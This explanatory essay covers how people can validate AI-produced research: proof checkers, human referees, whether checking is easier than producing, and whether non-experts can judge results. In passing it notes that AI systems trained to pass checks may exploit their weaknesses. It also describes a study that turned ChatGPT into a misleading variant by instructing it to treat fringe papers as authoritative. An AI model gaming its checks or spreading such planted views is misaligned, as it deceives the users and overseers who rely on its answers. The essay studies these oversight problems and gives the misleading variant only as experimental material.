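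*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends testing a single check by changing one assumption, constant or data value to see whether the check was using it, which is in effect a metamorphic test.

### Who checks the checker

Anyone who relies on planted errors has to trust whoever planted them and whoever marked the results. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, AI models planted the errors, AI systems reviewed the papers, and a panel of three AI models judged whether each review had found each error. A person checked these judgements for one paper. The panel's task was fairly easy because it had a list of the planted errors, so the detection rates are probably about right. The figures for false warnings in mathematics are less reliable, because the mathematics module of Skepthical, one of the systems under test, helped to judge those warnings.

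People could keep adding checkers indefinitely, each one judging the last. In practice, they stop at something they have other reasons to trust.

A program small enough for experts to inspect can check a formal proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, an expert who could make no sense of Alpöge's outline of the Riemann proof says that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Eigner and colleagues explain that this can work even if nobody understands the system that found the proof, because a mistake by that system can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass a sound checker. Checkers are not always sound, as the kernel bug of July 2026 showed.

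In the laboratory sciences, a chain of tools checking other tools can end at a measurement. A doctor who doubts a blood pressure cuff can compare it with a gauge that has been tested against a known pressure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that nature may be hard to understand but is not trying to deceive anyone. This gives measurement an advantage over checking one AI system with another, since a system trained to pass a check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses.

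A track record can also be enough, as it is for short-range weather forecasts. But a record applies only to similar cases and to the same version of the tool. An AI reviewer's performance also depends on its instructions. Detailed instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate on the astrophysics papers from 12 to 37 per cent, so a record from one prompt would be a poor guide to its performance with another.

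Where no such tool is available, people have to judge the result. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes a test called First Proof, whose second batch gave AI systems 10 hard mathematical problems. Two or three human referees graded the answers to each problem from "essentially flawless" to "rejected", without knowing which system had written them.

Human judgement is not perfectly reliable either. Jayaram and colleagues cite an experiment in which the NeurIPS conference sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of the papers, compared with the 35 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Acceptance depends on taste as well as correctness, so this figure probably overstates how often experts disagree about errors, but the result is still a good reason to ask more than one referee.

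### How much of validation to delegate

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much validation to delegate to machines. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that validation is the phase of research most open to delegation. They reason that confirming a result reproduces does not by itself produce new understanding, so scientists lose little by letting a machine do it, provided they understand the work and any correction that changes its results. In peer review, they would let AI check statistics, code and references, while a named person judges the central argument. They also want beginners to find and fix their own errors until they are competent, because people learn a good deal that way.

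Eigner and colleagues are more wary, particularly of using one language model to review another, because both may misread a claim in the same way. They recommend using tools that give different reasons to trust a result, such as a proof assistant and a numerical program. Someone should settle the list of claims before any tool runs, and each tool should work from the original wording. Otherwise, one misreading could spread to all of them.

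A person must then decide what the claims are, whether the tools interpreted them correctly, what to do about each mismatch, and whether the record of who did what is accurate. The person does not need to write code or proofs.

One reason to keep a person involved is that claims can be ambiguous. If a paper gives the largest value of some quantity as 0.37, the author may mean exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure. One reading could be true and the other false, and even a perfect reasoner might have to ask the author which was intended. In a small trial by Eigner and colleagues, the tools split an ambiguous claim into two readings, then proved one and refuted the other. Another part of the argument is a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into Lean is faithful. This is a weak reason by comparison, because people have no infallible method either.

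The two recommendations are compatible for most ordinary work. A researcher who understands an analysis can let software rerun it, test its units and search for errors, and then decide what the warnings mean. The recommendations conflict more when nobody understands the result and the only proposed check is another language model. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use such a result if it passed a check the field accepts, but would label it "verified" rather than "understood". Eigner and colleagues would not accept the second model's agreement as enough.

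It may also be hard to ensure that someone understands the work, as the AI-assisted teams in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues suggest. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by the company Pangram that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for one large machine learning conference in 2026, against the conference's rules. One response comes from Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, it requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand. This should help readers decide how much checking a paper still needs, but only if contributors answer honestly. One mathematician told the magazine that some authors already conceal their use of AI.

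## Whether checking is easier than producing

Plans for people to check what machines produce usually assume that checking is easier than producing. This is true of factoring, for example. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051, one can try dividing it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, goes in 97 times. Someone given the answer can check it with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051.

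The gap between checking factors and finding them, which internet security depends on, grows quickly with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, a computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

A search may also look hard only because nobody has found a better method. Factoring 8051 is quick for anyone who notices that it equals 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Nobody has proved that there is no comparable shortcut for factoring large numbers.

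### The P versus NP question

A certificate is extra information that lets a checker confirm a yes-answer. For the question "does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 89?", the number 83 is a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers all have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checking program V such that, for every input x,

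the answer for x is yes ⇔ V(x, c) accepts for some certificate c

The length of c and the running time of V must both be polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is a certificate, and a computer can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying all the possible groups. The definition of NP requires short certificates only for yes-answers, and nobody knows of one that would always show that no such group exists.

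P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes the answer is no but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not settle P versus NP, because the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar conjecture about calculations built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists have considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

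Even if P ≠ NP were proved, we would still know little about whether a particular machine result is easier to check than to produce. The proof would show that some problems in NP have no fast method that works for every input. Factoring might not be one of those problems, and even those problems might be easy on typical inputs. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that software can now solve many practical cases of problems that textbooks once treated as a reason to give up.

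The question "does this statement have a formal proof of at most n symbols?" fits the definition of NP well, because the proof itself is the certificate. If P = NP, a computer could in theory find such proofs efficiently. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls an old joke that whoever proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes. Producing proofs can become much easier in practice even while P versus NP stays open, as AI now finds many of them.

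### Four claims and their certificates

To conclude that a result is easy to check, one needs to know that a certificate exists, that it is short enough to check, and that the checker understands what it certifies. These conditions hold for some kinds of claim and fail for others:

| Claim | Certificate | Work needed to check it | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 and 97 are factors of 8051 | The two numbers | One multiplication | What a factor is |
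| This schedule is the fastest possible | A proof that no schedule is faster, if anyone has one | Anything from one line to an impractical amount | Which jobs and rules the schedule must cover |
| The drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg | None, though new measurements can support the claim | About as much as the original trial | How the trial chose, treated and measured patients |
| The drug has no side effects | None | No finite amount is enough | Which harms to look for, in whom and for how long |

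Suppose a factory has jobs of 4, 3, 3 and 2 hours and two identical machines. A program gives the 4-hour and 2-hour jobs to one machine and the others to the second, so both finish in 6 hours. No schedule can be faster, because two machines cannot do 12 hours of work in less than 6. If there are three 4-hour jobs instead, the total is still 12 hours, but the fastest schedule takes 8. The checker can no longer prove this by dividing the total by two, and has to use the fact that one machine must do two of the jobs. For a large factory, the only available proof that a schedule is the fastest may be the record of a very long search.

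The report of a drug trial is not a certificate in this sense, because it would look the same if the blood pressure cuffs had read too low. A second trial could test the claim, but it would need about as many patients to be as precise as the first.

A claim that a drug has no side effects is harder still to check, because no number of healthy patients can confirm it, though a few well-documented reactions can refute it. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of finding no cases. Such a trial can at most support a narrower claim, for example that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 suffers liver damage within a year.

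### The case for the asymmetry in research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led this research at OpenAI, proposed that AI do most of it while people concentrated on evaluating the results. The plan relied on evaluation being easier than generation, since otherwise it would not save effort.

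Besides problems in NP, Leike pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most relevant example is an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. Writing a paper for the conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions. That figure is limited evidence that reviewers judge papers correctly, because much of the agreement could arise by chance and two committees can agree on a paper that is wrong.

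Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, similarly argues from experience that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike adds that AI can make checking easier still. Finding a subtle bug in a large program is hard, but a model can point to a suspicious line, in effect supplying a certificate that the program is faulty, and a person can more easily judge whether that line is a bug.

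Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and many don't contain what their labels claim. He was least sure about work designed to deceive. If a checker can't safely run code because it may be malicious, writing new code might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in the old code.

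### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to NP is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that solutions are easy to check in general. His counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop. Writing one is easy, such as a single line that prints "hello", but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

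Christiano replied that this compares an easy case with a borderline one. Someone who has to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall can make it 12 inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Wentworth answered that borderline cases were a side issue and that a checker has to cope with any input, including one chosen to fool it.

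Another reply gave an example that seems better than halting. Anyone can easily produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two primes. Someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm this, which is very hard if the primes are large. But if the producer also supplies the primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime, which computers can do quickly. How hard the claim is to check therefore depends on what comes with it.

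In principle, checking need never be harder than solving if a known method reliably solves the problem, because the checker can run that method and ignore the certificate. But this helps only a checker who has the method and the resources to run it.

### Why a checker may have more to do

One weakness is enough to show that a program is insecure, but showing that it is secure requires considering every place a weakness could be. Christiano accepts this and thinks it explains almost all of the cases where checking is hard. He answers that AI can search for the flaws and people can confirm them. A commenter objected that repairing every bug a model finds does not show that none remain. That objection seems right for anyone who needs a flawless program, though the repairs still improve it.

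Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth claims that most goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he did not think to examine when he bought them. He later gave the example of a desk and screen that hold his neck at an awkward angle, which he noticed only once his neck was sore. Similarly, someone reading a data analysis may not notice that the analyst never recorded an important confounder, because no line of the code is wrong.

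Even a failure may not reveal whose work was bad. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the product fails about 63 per cent of the time. After a failure, the chance that any given worker's part was faulty is only 1.6 per cent, so finding out who was responsible would take a separate investigation.

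A producer can also avoid difficulties that a checker has to face. One commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that people writing code can stay within the techniques they understand well, but people checking others' code may have to deal with anything. For example, a statistician who distrusts complicated merges can write an analysis without them, but has to understand whatever merges an agent used when auditing its code.

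### Requiring work that is easy to check

The best answer to several of these problems is to refuse work that is hard to check. Christiano says that if he asked for a program that halts and could not tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back. He could accept only programs without loops or recursion (a program calling itself), because such programs always halt. Similarly, many websites do not let visitors post HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. Instead, they accept a simpler format that cannot do much damage.

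A user can choose to accept only machine results that come in a form that is easy to check, such as the factors along with the product, a lower bound along with the schedule, or an analysis that stops if any merge changes the number of patients. This rule raises the false alarm rate, because it rejects correct work that nobody could present simply. Some true claims may have no short certificate. Stating the requirement can also be hard. Wentworth argues that describing what a program should do in a formal language often takes as much work as writing the program.

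The rule fails if bad work can look simple and correct. Christiano asked for an example of a software flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would seldom notice such flaws, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that one could still look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it. Neither cited a count of flaws that take longer to confirm.

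Part of the disagreement is about what is being compared. As a critic of Wentworth's 2024 post pointed out, "checking is easier than producing" is a different claim from "checking is easy". Most people could not build a refrigerator but can tell that one keeps food cold, even if they overlook some of its defects. But a user who wants to rely on a machine result needs a check that misses few errors. A review that takes a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper may still not be good enough if it misses half of the serious errors. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, notes that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build but can be checked quickly. That is true of checking whether photographs load, but much less true of checking whether the site protects passwords.

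### When checking is the easier task

Checking is usually far easier than producing when the result is an explicit object, such as a factorization or a counterexample, or comes with a formal proof of a statement that the user understands. When a machine's answer is presented as the best possible, the ease of checking depends largely on whether the machine can also supply a proof that nothing better exists. Data analysis is an intermediate case, because counting rows and running the code on synthetic data may take less time than writing the code did but cannot rule out remaining errors.

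Claims about drugs or materials are usually harder to check than to produce, because running experiments takes much longer than suggesting a candidate. Claims that something is absent are the hardest to check unless the user can narrow them to a particular harm, group and period.

A check that is easy for a machine may be impossible for a person, because "quickly" in the definition of NP refers to a computer's steps. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes a million single-digit multiplications. At one per second, a person would need nearly 12 days without sleep. With one slip in every 10,000 steps, they would make about 100 mistakes. A person reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at ten seconds a line would need about 24 working years, while one program checked the exported proof in 28 minutes. In both cases a person can understand the claim and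 test the program on smaller examples, but has to leave the full check to the computer.

A person who manages to check every step may still not understand the result. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked all of it. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He really understood the result only years later, after he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

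## Whether people can check what they could not produce

A graduate student who checks a proof line by line has at least had some training in writing proofs. Many people who receive machine results have never produced anything of the kind. A doctor may get a trial analysis from an AI agent without ever having analysed a trial, and a company may get a recipe for a new alloy without employing a metallurgist. A sceptic could argue that they have no sound way to validate what they receive:

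1. Sound validation has to catch the errors that matter for the intended use.
2. People recognise some of these errors only through knowledge they gained by doing the work.
3. No tool or procedure can replace that knowledge.
4. Therefore, validation without generative expertise is unsound.

The conclusion follows only for results where all three premises hold, and for some results they don't. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051, and someone with years of experience in factoring would not find an error that the multiplication missed. The argument is much stronger in the cases of the doctor and the company.

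### How many errors a sound check may miss

The first premise is hard to deny, but it leaves open how many errors a checker may miss. If validation had to catch every important error, people with generative expertise would fail too. In an experiment published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

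In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented report of a drug trial to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68 per cent did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not list the rest, so the *BMJ* counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A failure to see that the conclusions were unsupported is harder to explain away. Research experience is evidently not enough to make someone a reliable checker.

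A more reasonable premise is that validation is sound if its miss rate is low enough for the intended use. A laboratory deciding which of ten candidate drugs to test first can tolerate several wrong predictions, because the tests will probably expose them. A hospital deciding on a dose can tolerate far fewer errors. The sceptic then has to show that people who could not produce a result themselves miss too many errors for its intended use.

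### Errors that take practice to notice

Several cases support the second premise, that some errors are visible only to people who have done the work. Schwartz had to know the physics well himself to find the wrong formula at the start of Claude's calculation. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a researcher who cannot program cannot faithfully check a simulation, however plausible an AI makes it sound. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014), a study of how physicists came to accept early evidence for gravitational waves, concludes that only other physicists are likely to judge some aspects of a physicist's work well.

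Studies of how people read proofs provide more systematic evidence. In 2003 Annie and John Selden gave eight undergraduates four arguments for a simple theorem, that if n² is a multiple of 3 then so is n. Only one argument was a valid proof, and another proved the converse instead, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n². The students' first verdicts were right 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. After they went back over the arguments in an interview, 81 per cent of their verdicts were right. They can hardly have become much better at writing proofs during the interview, so at least some of their original mistakes must have come from careless reading.

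Mathematicians read proofs differently from students. When Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded readers' eye movements in a 2012 study, students spent proportionately more time on surface features, while mathematicians moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines, apparently looking for the unstated reason one followed from the other. Keith Weber, who observed eight mathematicians checking proofs in 2008, found that they sometimes proved a doubtful step themselves, a part of checking that requires the ability to write proofs.

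Experts also disagree about what counts as a proof. In 2013 Inglis, Alcock, Weber and Mejía-Ramos reported that about a quarter of 109 research mathematicians judged a short argument in undergraduate calculus valid, while the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that they had different standards and had not simply overlooked a mistake.

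### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Mathematicians differ from undergraduates in talent and schooling as well as practice, so these comparisons cannot show that producing proofs makes people better at checking them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) comes closer to showing this, with a randomised experiment on programmers. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could consult a GPT-4o chat assistant that was able to write complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI.

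Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. They then took a quiz without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts, all of which are useful for checking AI-written code. It did not require writing code.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that chance alone would produce in about one experiment in a hundred. The assistant group was not significantly faster either. The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to participants without AI running into more errors and getting more practice at fixing them. They had not planned the comparison by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

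They also watched screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes on the tasks | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
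| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The last row is some evidence against the sceptic's view. Two people let the assistant write their code and still had the highest average score, apparently because they questioned it afterwards. If a larger study found the same, it would suggest that studying someone else's code can teach people as much about checking as writing their own. But these were only two people, and they may already have been unusually good programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also cautions that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

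The experiment took about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it cannot show how years of working with AI would affect their skills. The assistant it used is also old by now. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents that write code without a conversation, because composing questions made some participants think about the task. Their work is good evidence that delegating a task can leave people with less of the skill they need to check it, but it does not show that people can acquire that skill only by doing the task unaided.

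### Interactional expertise

Harry Collins, the sociologist who described the experimenters' regress, and his colleague Robert Evans propose another way to acquire it. They call the ability to do a field's work "contributory expertise", roughly the same as generative expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's talk and judgements, which people gain through long conversation with practitioners. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they make the bold conjecture that a person with only interactional expertise can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

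If they are right, the second premise is too strong. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that science already depends on judgements of this kind. Peer reviewers have rarely done exactly the work they are reviewing. The managers of a large physics project choose between technologies without contributing to the technical work day to day, and committees mostly discuss calculations that other people have done. Even a physicist learns only one or two of the many jobs in such a project and has to understand the rest through conversation.

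Collins and Evans test the idea with imitation games, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people, a member of the group who answers naturally and someone pretending to be a member. In one set of games, colour-blind people who had spent their lives talking with people who see colours pretended to have normal colour vision. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, report that judges who could see colours identified the pretenders no better than chance.

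### Collins among the gravitational wave physicists

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two games that tested what Collins himself had learned from gravitational wave physicists. He began interviewing them in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with any other group. He could not do their calculations or help to build their apparatus.

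In the first test, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a gravitational wave physicist. Nine other physicists in the field then read the answers with the names hidden. Seven could not tell who had written which answers, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

The second game, in 2015, had eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. Three gravitational wave physicists answered, as did three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself. Several groups then marked the answers in random order, giving each 1 to 4 points. The table shows the average totals out of 32.

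| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

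The physicists' marks show that Collins could still give convincing answers. The marks he gave are more relevant to validation, because marking an answer is a way of checking it. The physicists marked the specialists' answers 8 points higher than the astronomers' and 10 points higher than the social scientists'. Collins marked them 10 and 12 points higher. The social scientists who did not know the field saw almost no difference.

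Collins also marked some correct answers wrong. One question was about which sources of noise a future detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought the main one was the changing gravitational pull of moving air, and he marked the physicists down for saying otherwise. His answer had been correct a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground were a more serious problem. By then Collins was attending only about one meeting a year. He believes a short conversation would have brought him up to date on such points.

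### Doubts about fluent judgement

Critics have objected to the games because they excluded mathematics. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a 2007 book by Collins and Evans, points out that a single mathematical problem would expose the sociologist. An experimental gravitational wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a technical paper than a sociologist who could pass the game.

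Collins's second game provides a little evidence against that preference. The astronomers and astrophysicists scored well below him. Two physicists from other specialities also marked the answers. One clearly preferred the gravitational wave physicists' answers, but the other's marks were close to random. None of the eight questions required a calculation, however, and the astronomers and astrophysicists might have done much better than Collins on mathematical questions. Some of the most serious errors in machine results are in the mathematics, as in Schwartz's project.

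Other critics think the concept is too broad. Selinger and Mix, in *On interactional expertise*, object that it puts activists, journalists, critics and some science administrators on an equal footing. A reviewer in American Scientist criticises Collins and Evans for treating even normal colour vision as a form of expertise. If that criticism is fair, the games with colour-blind people are weak evidence about how well anyone can judge specialised research.

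Recognising a good short answer is also easier than finding one wrong step in a long, otherwise competent argument. Collins and Evans describe how Collins attempted something closer to the second task in 2000, when he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational wave project, about whether its detectors would work. Barish pointed out that a 40-metre prototype was already nearly quiet enough, so a 4-kilometre detector would gain the remaining sensitivity mostly from its length.

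Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to have enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise. But he regarded this as a technical problem that hard work would solve. Collins had found a real gap in the argument, helped by a dissatisfied LIGO scientist's objections, but he could not judge how serious it was. He accepted that the decision was Barish's. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so Barish's confidence seems to have been justified.

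Collins had less success when he tried to work out some principles of gravitational wave data analysis for himself. This led to another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt "futile". On this evidence, someone who talks with practitioners for long enough can learn to recognise many errors of concept and context, but finding errors inside a calculation seems to require the ability to calculate. Acquiring interactional expertise also saves little time, since Collins's most intensive period with the physicists lasted longer than most doctorates.

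Part of what Collins learned is also less useful for machine results. Physicists use an author's reputation to decide which papers to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper linking his old gravitational wave claims to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost so much credibility. An AI system can produce correct and wrong results on the same day in the same polished style, so its reputation is a poor guide to which results are correct.

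### What can stand in for experience

The third premise, that nothing can replace the missing knowledge, is often false for an individual checker. A nurse and a programmer can audit a trial analysis together even if neither could have produced it. But they have to understand each other. The programmer must know enough about clinics to ask why some patients disappeared from the data, which takes modest interactional expertise. Dividing the work also doesn't guarantee success. Brodeur and colleagues found that their teams missed most of the known errors in published papers.

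A checklist can pass on experience more easily. An inexperienced chemist can follow the advice of Leeman and colleagues to try known compounds before announcing a new material, and detailed instructions roughly doubled an AI reviewer's success in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. But the *BMJ* reviewers who received training after their first paper hardly improved, which suggests that advice may help busy people less. A checklist also can't include types of error that nobody has met yet, and new machines may well make some.

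Someone without expertise could ask a language model to judge a result for them, but would then have to know whether the model was sound. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two misleading versions of ChatGPT without retraining it. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a preprint site for unorthodox science, and instructed it to treat them as authoritative and not compare them with mainstream work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

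Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, they gave ordinary ChatGPT's answers between 6 and 10 and the altered version's between 0 and 2. One of the altered version's answers was that LIGO's signals were not ripples in spacetime. The three non-physicists on the team say they could not have told the good answers from the bad without the physicists' help. This is hard to believe of Collins on gravitational waves, but he had no comparable experience with the other subject, the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Interactional expertise in one part of physics may be little use in another.

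Testing a checking tool with planted errors also takes some expertise, because someone has to invent errors that are realistic but definitely wrong. Collins did this in his own area by asking several language models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO could not have detected a black hole that large because the signal's frequency would be too low. Only one or two models flagged the first problem, and none flagged the second. The test shows that someone who cannot do the physics can still plant errors that are hard to spot, although newer models may do better.

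All of these substitutes depend on people who have done the work. Practitioners write the checklists, and Collins learned what he knew about neutron stars from physicists. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for a whole community than for any one of its members.

### How many experts a community needs

Heidari and Mohseni accept that nobody has to understand all of a science, as long as the understanding is spread among people who can question one another. They note that when most researchers stopped doing their own statistical calculations, the specialists who wrote the software still knew how. With AI, a task could pass to a machine without anyone keeping the skill. People who can discuss the work fluently but not do it could not make up for that loss for long. Collins and Evans think a field's language would decay or become distorted without regular contact with people who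 do the work.

The number of experts needed depends on whether a field can reuse their work:

| Mode of validation | What people with generative expertise supply | When they have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Reliable checkers and reviewed definitions | For each new checker or concept |
| Plausibility check | The condition, and a statement of when it applies | For each new kind of result |
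| Statistical testing | The test and the choice of what to estimate | Sometimes once for many studies, but often for each data set |
| Re-derivation by a different method | The second derivation | For each result |
| Independent experiment | Working apparatus and suitable controls | For each new type of experiment, with supervision afterwards |

A few specialists can maintain a proof checker that thousands of people use. Re-derivation is much more demanding. If re-deriving each result took one expert a month, the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would take 31 years of expert time.

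Checking even one result may take several experts. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 29 per cent of the major errors in their first paper. If each reviewer independently had that chance of noticing a given error, two would catch it about half the time, and it would take nine to reach 95 per cent. Reviewers tend to notice the same errors, so the true number would be higher. A speciality with only three or four experts could not reach that standard by reading alone, and would also need other ways of validating the result.

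Experts also retire. A field that wants to keep 20 of them, each working for 35 years, needs about four new ones every seven years. If training takes eight years, about five people must be in training at any time, and more if some leave. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how much unaided practice the trainees would need.

It may be difficult to ensure that people practise working without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, with stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that rules about private work are hard to enforce, and recommend using examinations, talks and replies to reviewers to test what people can do without AI. A department could, for example, give doctoral students a machine result with a known error and ask them to find it, explain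 it and derive the correct answer.
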